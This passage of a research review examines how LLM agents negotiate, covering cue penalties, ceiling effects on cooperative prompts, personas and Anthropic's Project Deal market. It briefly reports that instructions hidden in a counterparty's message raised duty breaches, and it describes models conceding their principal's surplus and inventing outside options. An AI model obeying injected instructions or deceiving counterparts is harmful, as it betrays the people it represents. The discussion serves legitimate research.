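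GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average as a seller at every budget, but most of the other models earned about 9.6 times its total profit.

### What informative words cost

Zhang and colleagues found that models kept less of the surplus when the counterpart's messages contained useful information. They compared two pairs of counterparts. In each pair, both programs followed the same economic rules, but only one used language that reflected its stance. A conciliatory program would tend to sound warm and willing to move, and an aggressive one would tend to sound negative and press for a deal. The other program always sounded neutral and noncommittal. The researchers then subtracted one average from the other:

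cue penalty = surplus share with informative words − surplus share with neutral words

Accurate information had a negative estimated effect on earnings for all 13 models, even though a negotiator in this setting could ignore the words and bargain as before. The effect ranged from −0.009 for GPT-5.4 to −0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and the 95% interval excluded zero for nine models. In a bargaining zone worth 40, the largest loss is about 2.5, or roughly 9% of what Claude Opus 4.6 normally earned.

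TERMS-Bench attributes the cue penalty to models conceding too much in response to warm words and becoming brittle under pressure. Conceding to warmth would be the benchmark's clearest sign of deference, since the words changed what the models did without changing the counterpart's rules. But the penalty is an average over warm, neutral and hostile messages, so it shows that the words hurt the models without showing which ones did. A model might have lost most of its surplus by reacting badly to threats, and none by responding to kindness. Most models did earn their lowest shares against a separate, openly hostile counterpart, but that program also bargained harder, so tone alone can't explain the low shares.

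Liu also tested tactics that changed only the other side's words. Neither a false deadline nor an invented company policy capping the offer significantly affected how often the agents succeeded or broke a duty. Liu's measure of success doesn't include the size of the surplus, so a deadline could still have made the agents settle for somewhat worse prices. But hiding an instruction in the counterparty's message, such as an order to accept or to reveal the client's identity details, raised the share of scenarios with a breach by 16 percentage points.

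The cue penalty also shrank when the models had a public price to rely on. A buyer who can see what a product usually costs has less need to judge an offer by how friendly the seller sounds. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 of the models, using real products and price histories from Amazon. The models again made no bad deals, and their ranking by surplus barely changed. But the penalty fell for all 11, by a median of 0.040, which is large next to the original penalties of 0.009 to 0.063.

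## Whether cooperative prompts have room to work

If friendly words from the other side can change how a model bargains, instructions from its own principal should be able to as well. A cooperative prompt instructs the model to be conciliatory, fair or altruistic, or gives it a persona with those traits. If the deference explanation is right, such a prompt will do little because the outcome is already near its maximum without it (a ceiling effect).

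A model that already closes every deal can still have plenty of room to make larger concessions, and an experiment that counts only deals won't detect them.

### How a ceiling hides an effect

Suppose a researcher runs 100 negotiations with a plain prompt and 100 with a cooperative one, and every negotiation has a bargaining zone. The model closes 97 deals with the plain prompt and 100 with the cooperative one. That gain of three deals is the largest the cooperative prompt could have produced.

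Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the prompt made no difference. There are three failures among the 200 negotiations, and the chance that all three fall in the plain group is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 0.123

A result with all three failures in the cooperative group would be just as lopsided, so the p-value is twice this, or about 0.25. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The table shows the p-value when the cooperative prompt closes all 100 deals.

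| Deals closed with the plain prompt | p-value |
|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 1.00 |
| 98 of 100 | 0.50 |
| 97 of 100 | 0.25 |
| 96 of 100 | 0.12 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.059 |
| 94 of 100 | 0.029 |

Even if a model closed every deal with the cooperative prompt, the improvement would be statistically significant only if it closed 94 or fewer with the plain prompt. Nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested closed at least 95% of their feasible deals, so an experiment of this size would have almost no chance of showing that a cooperative prompt raises their agreement rate. More runs would help, since closing 194 of 200 deals with the plain prompt and all 200 with the cooperative one would give a p-value of 0.03. But that gain is only 3 percentage points, which few principals would notice.

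A competitive prompt has far more room to change the agreement rate in the same experiment. A drop from 97 deals to 89 would give a p-value of 0.049, and agreement could fall much further. A researcher who tried both prompts might conclude that the model responds only to the competitive one, even if it was equally sensitive to both.

### Designs that leave room

Measuring the agent's share of the surplus avoids most of the problem. Suppose a selling agent keeps half of the surplus on average, and its share varies between negotiations with a standard deviation of 0.2 (invented numbers). With 100 negotiations per prompt, the standard error of the difference in average share between two prompts is 0.2 × √(2/100), or 0.028. A cooperative prompt that lowered the average share from 0.50 to 0.44 would then give a p-value of about 0.03, even if the agreement rate stayed the same.

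In the supply-contract experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the most capable models reached agreement every time, so no prompt could have raised their agreement rate. But they took so long to agree that, after the cost of delay, they realised only 65.3% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 96.4% for perfectly rational parties. A cooperative prompt that got these models to settle sooner could have recovered some of the difference.

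Narrow bargaining zones also help because they lower the baseline agreement rate. When the zone runs from 60 to 62 instead of from 60 to 100, a seller who opens at 95 has to come down almost to its limit before any deal is possible, so more negotiations should fail. Extra deals within the zone are still good ones, so a higher agreement rate still indicates better outcomes.

In no-deal cases, a model that respects its limit makes no deals, so a cooperative prompt has room to raise the deal rate from zero. If the prompt led the model to make deals in six of 100 negotiations, the p-value would be 0.029, calculated as in the table. Such a result would also show that the prompt made the model careless with its principal's money, which a count of feasible deals can't show.

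A cooperative prompt may change nothing because the model was already at its ceiling or because it ignored the prompt. A competitive prompt of similar length in the same place can help distinguish the two. If it changes the result, the model evidently responds to instructions of this kind. If neither prompt changes anything, a ceiling isn't the explanation.

The comparison also needs a neutral prompt. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), agents with compromising or collaborating styles often settled disputes, while agents with a competing style settled significantly fewer. That gap alone doesn't show whether the compromising and collaborating styles raised the settlement rate or the competing style lowered it.

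### Low agreement without a cooperative prompt

Some negotiations have baselines far below 97%. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, had models play roles in negotiations with outside options. Models that weren't explicitly told to cooperate had a success rate 50–80% lower than models that were, and 50–60% lower than people in past studies.

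It isn't clear whether these figures are relative reductions or percentage points, but either way the models succeeded at most half the time without the instructions, which left a lot of room for improvement. If they succeeded 90% of the time with the instructions, for example, their success rate without them would be 18% to 45% if the figures are relative reductions, or 10% to 40% if they are percentage points.

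Jiang and Akçakır also tried to induce cooperation indirectly by giving the models personality traits. Agreeableness had only a marginal effect, and no other trait had a systematic one. A model may therefore respond to an order to cooperate but not to a description of itself as agreeable, and an experimenter who tried only the description might wrongly conclude that the model had no room to become more cooperative. The conference proceedings contain only an abstract of the study, which omits the names of the models, the details of the task and the number of negotiations. The result is still good evidence that such a ceiling isn't inevitable, but we can't infer much from it about how often one occurs.

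Although agreeableness has mattered little in other work, *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of three models in which it was the main trait promoting cooperation.

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) gives a clearer picture of the baseline. It varied the buyer's persona, the language and the seller's urgency. In English, neutral buyers facing a seller in no hurry reached agreement in only 11.1% of negotiations and abandoned the rest. Cooperative buyers reached agreement in 98.6%, averaged over both levels of urgency.

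In this experiment, the cooperative prompt created a ceiling on agreement. Across all buyers, agreement was 52.5% in English and 77.3% in Korean, but cooperative buyers agreed in 98.6% of negotiations in both languages. A researcher who tested only cooperative buyers would have concluded that language had no effect.

Baseline agreement rates are also low when more than two parties have to agree. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents without help judging whom to trust reached agreement 47.0% of the time in one set of runs and 36.5% in another.

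García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, re-ran a benchmark in which six parties negotiate five issues in building a sports complex. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum requirements of at least five parties, including two with a veto. The instructions already encourage the agents to cooperate and compromise, yet GPT-4o mini reached a successful final deal in only 3 of 10 games when its prompt didn't guide its reasoning. With prompts that set out steps such as inferring the other parties' preferences, it succeeded in 7 or 8.

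In the games without guidance, the lack of a good method seems to have held agents back more than a lack of goodwill. Goodwill also had few ways to affect the outcome, because the software automatically accepted the final deal for every agent whose minimum it met. A cooperative agent therefore couldn't accept the deal more readily than a selfish one. It could only make different proposals or try to persuade the agent who proposed the final deal.

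The number of games also matters. With 10 games per condition, even an increase from 3 successes to 8 isn't significant (p = 0.07), so a null result from an experiment this small would not be evidence of a ceiling.

Even a persona that helps can leave agreement low. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents settled only 20% of their disputes over a refund. In a collaborative survival exercise, highly agreeable agents reached a consensus 90% of the time, compared with 70% for disagreeable agents. How much a cooperative prompt can raise agreement therefore depends heavily on the task.

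### Agreeable and hostile personas

The best comparison of friendly and hostile prompts comes from Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* They gave the same persona to the buyer and the seller of a consumer product. The agents used separate commands to name a price, accept an offer or end the talks. Each model played 100 negotiations per condition.

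Keluskar and colleagues built the personas from pairs of adjectives that psychologists use to measure agreeableness. The hostile prompt began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and the agreeable one used the opposite adjectives. Because a model might react to the insulting words instead of the trait, they also wrote a blunt but civil version, which described the agent as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus.

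| Model | Agreeable | No persona | Blunt | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 0% |

The agreeable persona nearly doubled the agreement rate for GPT-4o and Claude. DeepSeek's rate also rose, but the increase could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). A fourth model, Grok-3, never reached a deal under any persona, so a low baseline agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a cooperative prompt will raise it.

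Keluskar and colleagues argue that training has already made models so agreeable that asking for more agreeableness achieves little. They write that the agreeable persona had no significant effect on outcomes except for GPT-4o in bargaining. Their own results for Claude contradict this. With the agreeable persona, Claude's deals rose from 31 to 60 in 100 negotiations, which is very unlikely to be chance, at least if the negotiations are independent. Another table puts Claude's baseline at 40%, but an increase from 40 to 60 would still give a p-value of about 0.007.

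The saturation argument is much stronger for how the models talk. When GPT-4o worked in a team of coding agents, disagreements made up roughly 0% of the communicative acts in its messages, both without a persona and with the agreeable one. The hostile persona raised this to 45%. An agreeable prompt can't reduce disagreement below zero, so this is a floor effect. A model can therefore be as polite as the measure allows and still refuse most of the deals it is offered.

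With a hostile persona, GPT-4o still moved away from its opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the 95% without a persona, but it almost never accepted an offer. The persona seems to have mainly affected its final decision to accept. DeepSeek, by contrast, moved from its opening offer much less often with the hostile persona, in 47% of negotiations compared with 88% without a persona.

The blunt persona cut GPT-4o's agreement rate from 37% to 16%, while the hostile adjectives cut it to 1%. Low agreeableness therefore probably reduces agreement even without hostile wording, but an experiment that used only hostile adjectives would exaggerate how much ordinary tough bargaining reduces it.

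These results are evidence against a general ceiling on agreement rates, but they don't show that the agreeable agents served their principals better. Both sides had the agreeable persona, and the agreement rate doesn't reflect the price. The extra deals may include good ones that the neutral agents missed and bad ones that they rightly refused.

### Personas that move the price

A persona can change the price a lot even when the agreement rate has little room to rise. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, had six models from 2024 haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. They gave each side one of six personas or none and ran 1,737 negotiations of up to ten turns.

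Only 5.5% of these ended in what the study calls a draw. Draws include failed negotiations and apparently also sales at exactly 50, the midpoint, so the agreement rate was at least 94.5%. The average prices still differed widely between personas:

| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| None | 47.5 | 51.0 |
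| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |

A seller with no persona earned an average of 7.5 above its cost, and the cooperative persona reduced this to 3.9, about half. That is a large loss for someone selling through the agent, and the agreement rate would not reflect it.

The competitive persona raised the seller's price by 8.4, while the cooperative one lowered it by 3.7. Sellers with no persona already sold closer to their cost than to the buyer's limit, so they had less room to lower the price than to raise it, which could explain the difference.

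The same argument doesn't apply to buyers. Without a persona they paid 51.0, which was 9 below their limit and 11 above the seller's cost, so they had nearly as much room to concede as to gain. Yet the cooperative persona raised the price they paid by only 1.4, while the competitive one lowered it by 4.6. These models may already have bargained somewhat like cooperative buyers by default, as the deference explanation predicts. The competitive instruction may also have been stronger. One example in the paper tells the buyer to be "a cutthroat negotiator" and to push aggressively, and it is hard to write a cooperative instruction of equal force.

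Some sellers also sold below their own cost. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold above 50 in only 16 of its 294 negotiations as a seller, and its average price was 40.07. Its other sales must have averaged less than 40, so on the whole it lost money on them. Measuring surplus doesn't fully solve the ceiling problem if a study averages losing deals with good ones, because a cooperative prompt might cause more losses that the study doesn't count separately.

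Jeon and colleagues found that personas influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most and GPT-4 Turbo the least. Researchers who tested only one of these models would have reached quite different conclusions about how much cooperative prompts can change behavior, depending on which one they chose.

### Personas that work backwards

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, altruistic, competitive and selfish roles in the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote three versions of each role so that their results wouldn't depend on a single wording. As controls, they used "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and no role at all. GPT-3.5 followed its roles to some extent, more so in the dictator game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

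Giving newer models a cooperative or selfish role doesn't always shift their behavior in the intended direction. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had copies of five models play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds with the instruction "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They also multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change which choice earns the most.

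The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. In the games with the smallest payoffs, no payoff was greater than 1.

| Model | Smallest payoffs | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |

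With the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff scale. A ceiling effect can't explain this result. It can hide the benefit of a cooperative prompt when models already cooperate almost all the time, but it can't cause a selfish prompt to increase cooperation.

Han and colleagues didn't establish a cause. The models may have misread the payoffs, which the prompt stated as penalties to minimise. Each player gets a penalty of 6 if both choose option A, or 2 if both choose option B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B gets 10. Option B is therefore the cooperative choice.

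If a model mistook these penalties for rewards, option B would always seem to earn it more (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), and option A would always seem to give its partner more. The selfish persona would then lead the model to choose B and the cooperative persona would lead it to choose A, which is the reversal the study found. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easier to make because they described penalties but told the model to maximise a reward. This could explain some of the reversals, but it doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only with very small numbers.

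The experiment had no version without a persona, so it can't show how cooperative the models were by default. But it does show that a prompt can have little average effect even when a model has room to cooperate more. GPT-5.4 Nano's difference was only 2 percentage points with the larger payoffs, although the model cooperated in no more than 68% of its decisions at any scale. An average near zero might also occur because a prompt raises cooperation in some languages or at some scales and lowers it in others.

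### Instructions in a real market

The most realistic test of negotiating instructions is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company set up a market for its employees in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then traded without further human involvement.

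Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and the employees exchanged their belongings according to one of them. In that version, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two of the other versions randomly assigned about half the employees to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Some employees wanted their agents to be nice to their colleagues, and others wanted them to bargain hard. One asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Claude then read the interviews and classified which employees had given aggressive instructions, so that the researchers could compare the results:

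- Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.43).
- The items they sold brought in about $6 more. These sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant (p = 0.275).
- Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which could also be chance (p = 0.778).

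A ceiling would not produce this result, because it would stop only friendly instructions from working. The aggressive ones should still have had a large effect, as they did in the experiments by Keluskar and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues.

The agents followed at least some of their instructions. One employee asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in its listings and while haggling over a bicycle. An agent can evidently adopt a style without changing the prices it will accept. That would explain the result without a ceiling effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic didn't assign the instructions at random.

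People who ask for aggressive bargaining may differ from people who ask for friendliness in what they own or want. Adjusting for asking prices helps if the aggressive sellers had more valuable belongings, but if high asking prices were part of their strategy, the adjustment removes some of the effect it was meant to measure. The comparison group also mixed employees who asked for friendliness with employees who didn't, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of friendliness alone.

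The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of aggressive instructions on buyers, calculated from the p-value, runs from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. Buyers represented by Opus instead of Haiku paid $2.45 less on average, and Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. But the interval includes savings larger than $2.45, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than the better model did.

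Another market experiment seems to suggest the opposite. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Imas and colleagues had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them, and the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two results. They can both be right if many differences between prompts affect the price but a general request to be aggressive matters little.

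A better test would give each person an aggressive agent in one version of the market and a friendly one in another, with the same goods and price limits in both. Anthropic made a similar comparison between models by giving some employees Opus in one version and Haiku in another. Detecting a difference of a dollar or two would still take many more deals than the 782 that the agents made across all four versions. Experiments on that scale are possible. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a prompt-writing competition in which participants' agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations.

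## Whether high agreement shows deference or skill

A prompt that raises a model's agreement rate may make it a better negotiator or only make it more willing to concede. Good negotiators also concede, often in a friendly way, so distinguishing skill from deference requires looking at what the model gets in return for each concession.

### What skilled conciliation looks like

Suppose a car dealer can include an extended warranty that costs the dealer $200 and is worth $600 to the buyer. The dealer's agent could include the warranty for free, leaving the dealer $200 worse off, or ask for $400 more in return, leaving the dealer and the buyer each $200 better off. In both cases, the buyer gets a friendly offer of a warranty and the car is sold.

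A skilled agent gets something for what it gives up. It also finds trades that increase the two sides' combined gain. An agent that refused to discuss the warranty would save the dealer $200 but lose a joint gain of $400. A skilled agent also keeps bargaining while a better deal is likely. If the buyer first offers $250 for the warranty, asking for $400 makes sense unless the delay, or the risk of losing the buyer, would cost more than the extra $150.

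An agent may do badly on these tests because it is deferential or because it is bad at strategy. It might give the warranty away because the buyer asked for it, or because it never worked out that the buyer would pay for it. Either way, the dealer loses $200. But deference should produce mistakes that favour the other side, whether the agent is buying or selling, while a poor strategist should sometimes ask for too much.

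Joint value can't settle the matter alone, since the agent that gave the warranty away also created the full $400.

### A trading game with people, models and a calculating program

In *Strategic Tradeoffs*, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of copies of a purpose-built program. Each player began with 10 chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours.

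Each player had three turns to propose a swap, which the other two could accept or refuse. The researchers paid people real money for their gains.

The program in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* was a Bayesian agent, which kept probabilities for what each chip colour was worth to the other players and updated them after every answer. It proposed the swap with the best combination of its own gain and the chance that somebody would accept. When others proposed swaps, it accepted any that raised the value of its chips.

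The table shows the results for the three-colour games. The last two columns give the average amount the proposer gained from accepted swaps and would have gained from refused ones.

| Players | Group surplus, as a share of the maximum | Proposer's gain, accepted | Proposer's gain, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 |
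| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 |

Groups of GPT-4o agents did about as well as groups of people, but their accepted proposals earned the proposer just over a third as much as people's did. The researchers call these proposals concessionary and report that other models usually accepted them. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and were refused more often. The program asked for the most and was often refused, yet its groups earned the most.

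Group surplus doesn't show how much a GPT-4o agent loses by making generous proposals, because everyone takes a turn as proposer and the agent can get back what it gave away when another copy proposes. The Bayesian program would probably not be as generous in return, but the researchers never put the two in the same group, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o would lose to it.

Accepting swaps readily wasn't the models' main weakness, since the program also accepted every profitable swap. The decision was also easy for the models, because the prompt stated exactly how much each swap would change their wealth.

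Proposing was harder, and the comparison with people was uneven here because the human players' screen calculated what their chips would be worth after a proposed swap, while the models had to calculate this themselves. Some of the models' proposals lost money, although the prompt told them never to make such proposals. In the games with two colours, Gemini's accepted proposals cost it an average of $0.31. Players could not press each other for better offers in conversation, so miscalculation explains these losses at least as well as deference does.

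But arithmetic mistakes alone should also have produced many greedy proposals. GPT-4o's proposals earned it little whether or not anyone accepted them, which suggests a preference for safe offers. The researchers say caution, a dislike of unequal outcomes or training on cooperative dialogues could explain this, but they didn't test any of these.

Two smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead offered one chip for one chip in about 90% of their proposals, with almost no gain for themselves. They rarely proposed a loss, and their groups earned much less than people did. This seems more like a failure to look for good trades than a wish to please.

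GPT-4o also committed its chips too early. In the study's example, a player values blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10, and gains $1.80 by accepting nine blue for nine red. The next proposer offers ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left. A skilled player might have made the same choice, since nobody could know a better offer was coming.

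### Concessions that bring little back

Cosentino and colleagues tested more directly whether models get something for their concessions. Two agents running Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had private weights for these terms. In some conditions, an agent also saw a ranking of the other side's priorities, with advice never to concede those terms without getting something in return.

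The table shows average results from 100 negotiations per condition. A score of 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better by 0.069, which is unlikely to be chance. The seller did worse by 0.044, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.09, calculated from the standard errors), but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

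Cosentino and colleagues also report that information slightly raised the two sides' combined score, but their averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the combined score falls from 0.95 to 0.87 when only the seller is informed. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 22%, which deference doesn't predict, although the rise could be chance.

To see how the concessions worked, the researchers compared two numbers for each turn:

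- concession = how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted
- own gain = the average movement in the agent's favour on its own top priorities

A skilled agent should usually gain when it makes concessions. In these negotiations, the conceding agent's gain was typically near zero or negative, and the informed side tended to get the least in return.

The second measure can miss good trades because it gives all the top priorities equal weight. Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.5 on price and 0.1 on delivery gains 0.2 on price and gives up 0.3 on delivery. Its score rises by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.07, but the measure would record an average loss of 0.05. The measure would also miss a trade in which the other side made a concession in return a turn later.

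The final deals support the same conclusion, though. Sellers often agreed to the model or interior the buyer preferred, but the price in those deals differed by less than $1,000 from the price in deals where the buyer gave way.

Qwen's sellers moved towards their estimates of the buyer's preferences, while its buyers moved away from their estimates of the seller's. The sellers' behaviour could be deference, but a general habit of giving way should appear in both roles. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, buyers and sellers were both accommodating, so the buyers' behaviour depends on the model.

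The prompt may also have encouraged concessions. It included the line "Making a deal is important!" and a request to consider accepting reasonable offers. Both sides received these instructions, so they can't explain why Qwen's sellers conceded more than its buyers.

Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price proposed by either side was also a much better predictor of the final price than how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Staying near the first number, whoever named it, looks more like a simple rule for reaching a price than like giving way to the other side. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so some other feature of the negotiations might explain part of the link.

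Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by making both agents plan a trade before every offer. Each agent had to name something to give up, something to demand in return and a package linking the two. This didn't bring informed agents' deals closer to the efficient frontier, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The result suggests that the models needed more than a reminder to ask for something back.

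In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories but wanted the allowance back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible trades, but they cancelled each other out. The agents lacked a plan that lasted more than one turn, but neither was deferring to the other.

The models used information to create some joint value. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the average distance from the efficient frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053, much more than chance would explain. The models were better at finding a good deal for the pair than at claiming a larger share of it. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 earned much more in TERMS-Bench once they knew the other side's actual limit, which is simpler to use than a list of priorities.

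### The same house, sold by people and by models

*LLM Rationalis?* compares the concessions that people and models make when negotiating the same house sale. People had already played the scenario, and four small OpenAI models then played it 100 times each against copies of themselves. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000.

| Negotiators | Median price in conversation | Median price with numbers only | Average turns in conversation |
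|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 |

Two of the models typically sold at the seller's minimum price, which left the seller no surplus. They took almost as many turns as people did, so haste doesn't explain the result. Prices barely changed when the two sides could exchange only numbers, so friendly or forceful language doesn't explain it either.

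Every dollar these sellers gave up went to a buyer running the same model. If the model generally deferred, its buyers should have conceded too. The prompts printed for the study's later tests suggest a simpler explanation. They set the buyer's target at $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum. If the main test used that target too, both sides had the same number in their instructions and an obvious price to agree on.

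People may have agreed on the market price rather than deliberately dividing the surplus evenly. Both sides saw the prices of three nearby houses, which had all sold for between $124 and $125 per square foot. At that rate, this 1,846-square-foot house was worth almost exactly $230,000. A model selling the house with the same information had a good argument for $230,000 but usually didn't get that price.

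In a later test, the researchers gave the two sides different amounts of bargaining power, such as a seller in no hurry or a buyer with no other house in view. They ran each of six scenarios with and without the facts about the house. Without those facts, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in every scenario. With them, it was between $230,000 and $233,800, which gave the seller 50% to 88% of the surplus. A fixed tendency to defer can't explain such a large change in the same model.

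The models were much less responsive to bargaining power. When given the facts about the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, while GPT-4.1-nano settled at the buyer's maximum of $235,000 in five. At each of these prices, one copy gains nothing from the deal, but which copy loses depends on the model and the prompt. This pattern fits weak strategy better than a shared tendency to please.

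The study also fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *d* is the centre of the offers, *b* is half the distance they cover, *a* is how abruptly they move and *c* sets when they move. From this the researchers calculated the rigidity score mentioned earlier:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × number of turns)

The score is near 1 when an agent makes its concessions in a short burst and near 0 when it spreads them across the negotiation. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. Model sellers scored similarly, from 0.56 to 0.74, but model buyers scored only 0.008 to 0.39.

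The shape of the concessions is poor evidence of who gave way. *LLM Rationalis?* interprets the lowest score, for GPT-4.1-mini's buyer, as a sign of over-compliance, but that buyer typically paid $225,000 and captured the whole surplus. Its offers may have moved so little that they contained no burst for the curve to capture. GPT-4o-mini's seller scored slightly higher than human sellers and still sold at its minimum.

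The models also bluffed. o4-mini invented an outside option in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people, which is hard to reconcile with simple deference.

### Slow agreement and unequal shares

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, and the seller doesn't. When demand is high, perfectly rational parties agree in the first round. The models reached agreement in 99.5% of these cases but took 2.88 rounds on average. Agents that accepted whatever the other side first proposed would have finished much sooner.

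If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, taking 2.88 rounds instead of one reduces the surplus by about 18%.

Some of this delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, but buyers expected to need about 80 units if their demand was high and about 40 if it was low. The offer suited neither type of buyer, so the two sides needed another. GPT-5.2 seems to have gained nothing from its extra rounds at lower reasoning effort, because giving it more time to reason shortened its negotiations without significantly changing the total surplus before delay costs or how the two sides divided it.

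When models of different strength negotiated, holding out was associated with better results. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a GPT-5.2 seller kept 62.1% of the surplus, while a seller running the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 47.7%. Both sellers reached agreement every time. If the stronger model were just more accommodating, it should have kept less.

The researchers also paired the best models from three companies in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal. The table shows each model's average share against the other two. Qwen3-Max's share as a buyer is calculated from the separate pairings.

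| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |

Where the agreement rate was 100%, average shares ranged from 27% to 67%. Gemini often opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus and still reached a deal every time, so its agreement rate can't be a sign of softness. Qwen did badly as a seller but reasonably well as a buyer, which suggests a weakness in selling more than a general tendency to give way.

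Another result is harder to interpret. When the prompt made the buyer much less patient than the seller, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was about 13%, but model buyers received 40.2%. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer's predicted share was about 91%, but model buyers received 70.9%. The splits could be more even than predicted because the agents preferred fairness, because they were equally deferential, or because they failed to see how much the other side's impatience was worth.

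### Whether warmth pays

A negotiator can benefit from warmth without being deferential. The largest body of evidence on this comes from a prompt-writing competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the competition involved 182,812 negotiations between agents prompted by 286 people. According to the summary in *LLM Rationalis?*, an earlier report of the competition found that agents perceived as warm reached agreement more often and created more value in negotiations where a good trade could benefit both sides.

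Creating more value suggests some skill, because an agent that only accepted offers would miss trades it had to propose itself. But the finding doesn't show who received the value, so a warm agent might be skilled or might just be giving away things the other side wants.

Participants also chose their own prompts, as employees did in Anthropic's Project Deal, so the people who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Warmth may have worked partly by making the other agent more accommodating, since models in TERMS-Bench kept less of the surplus when the counterpart's tone reflected its stance.

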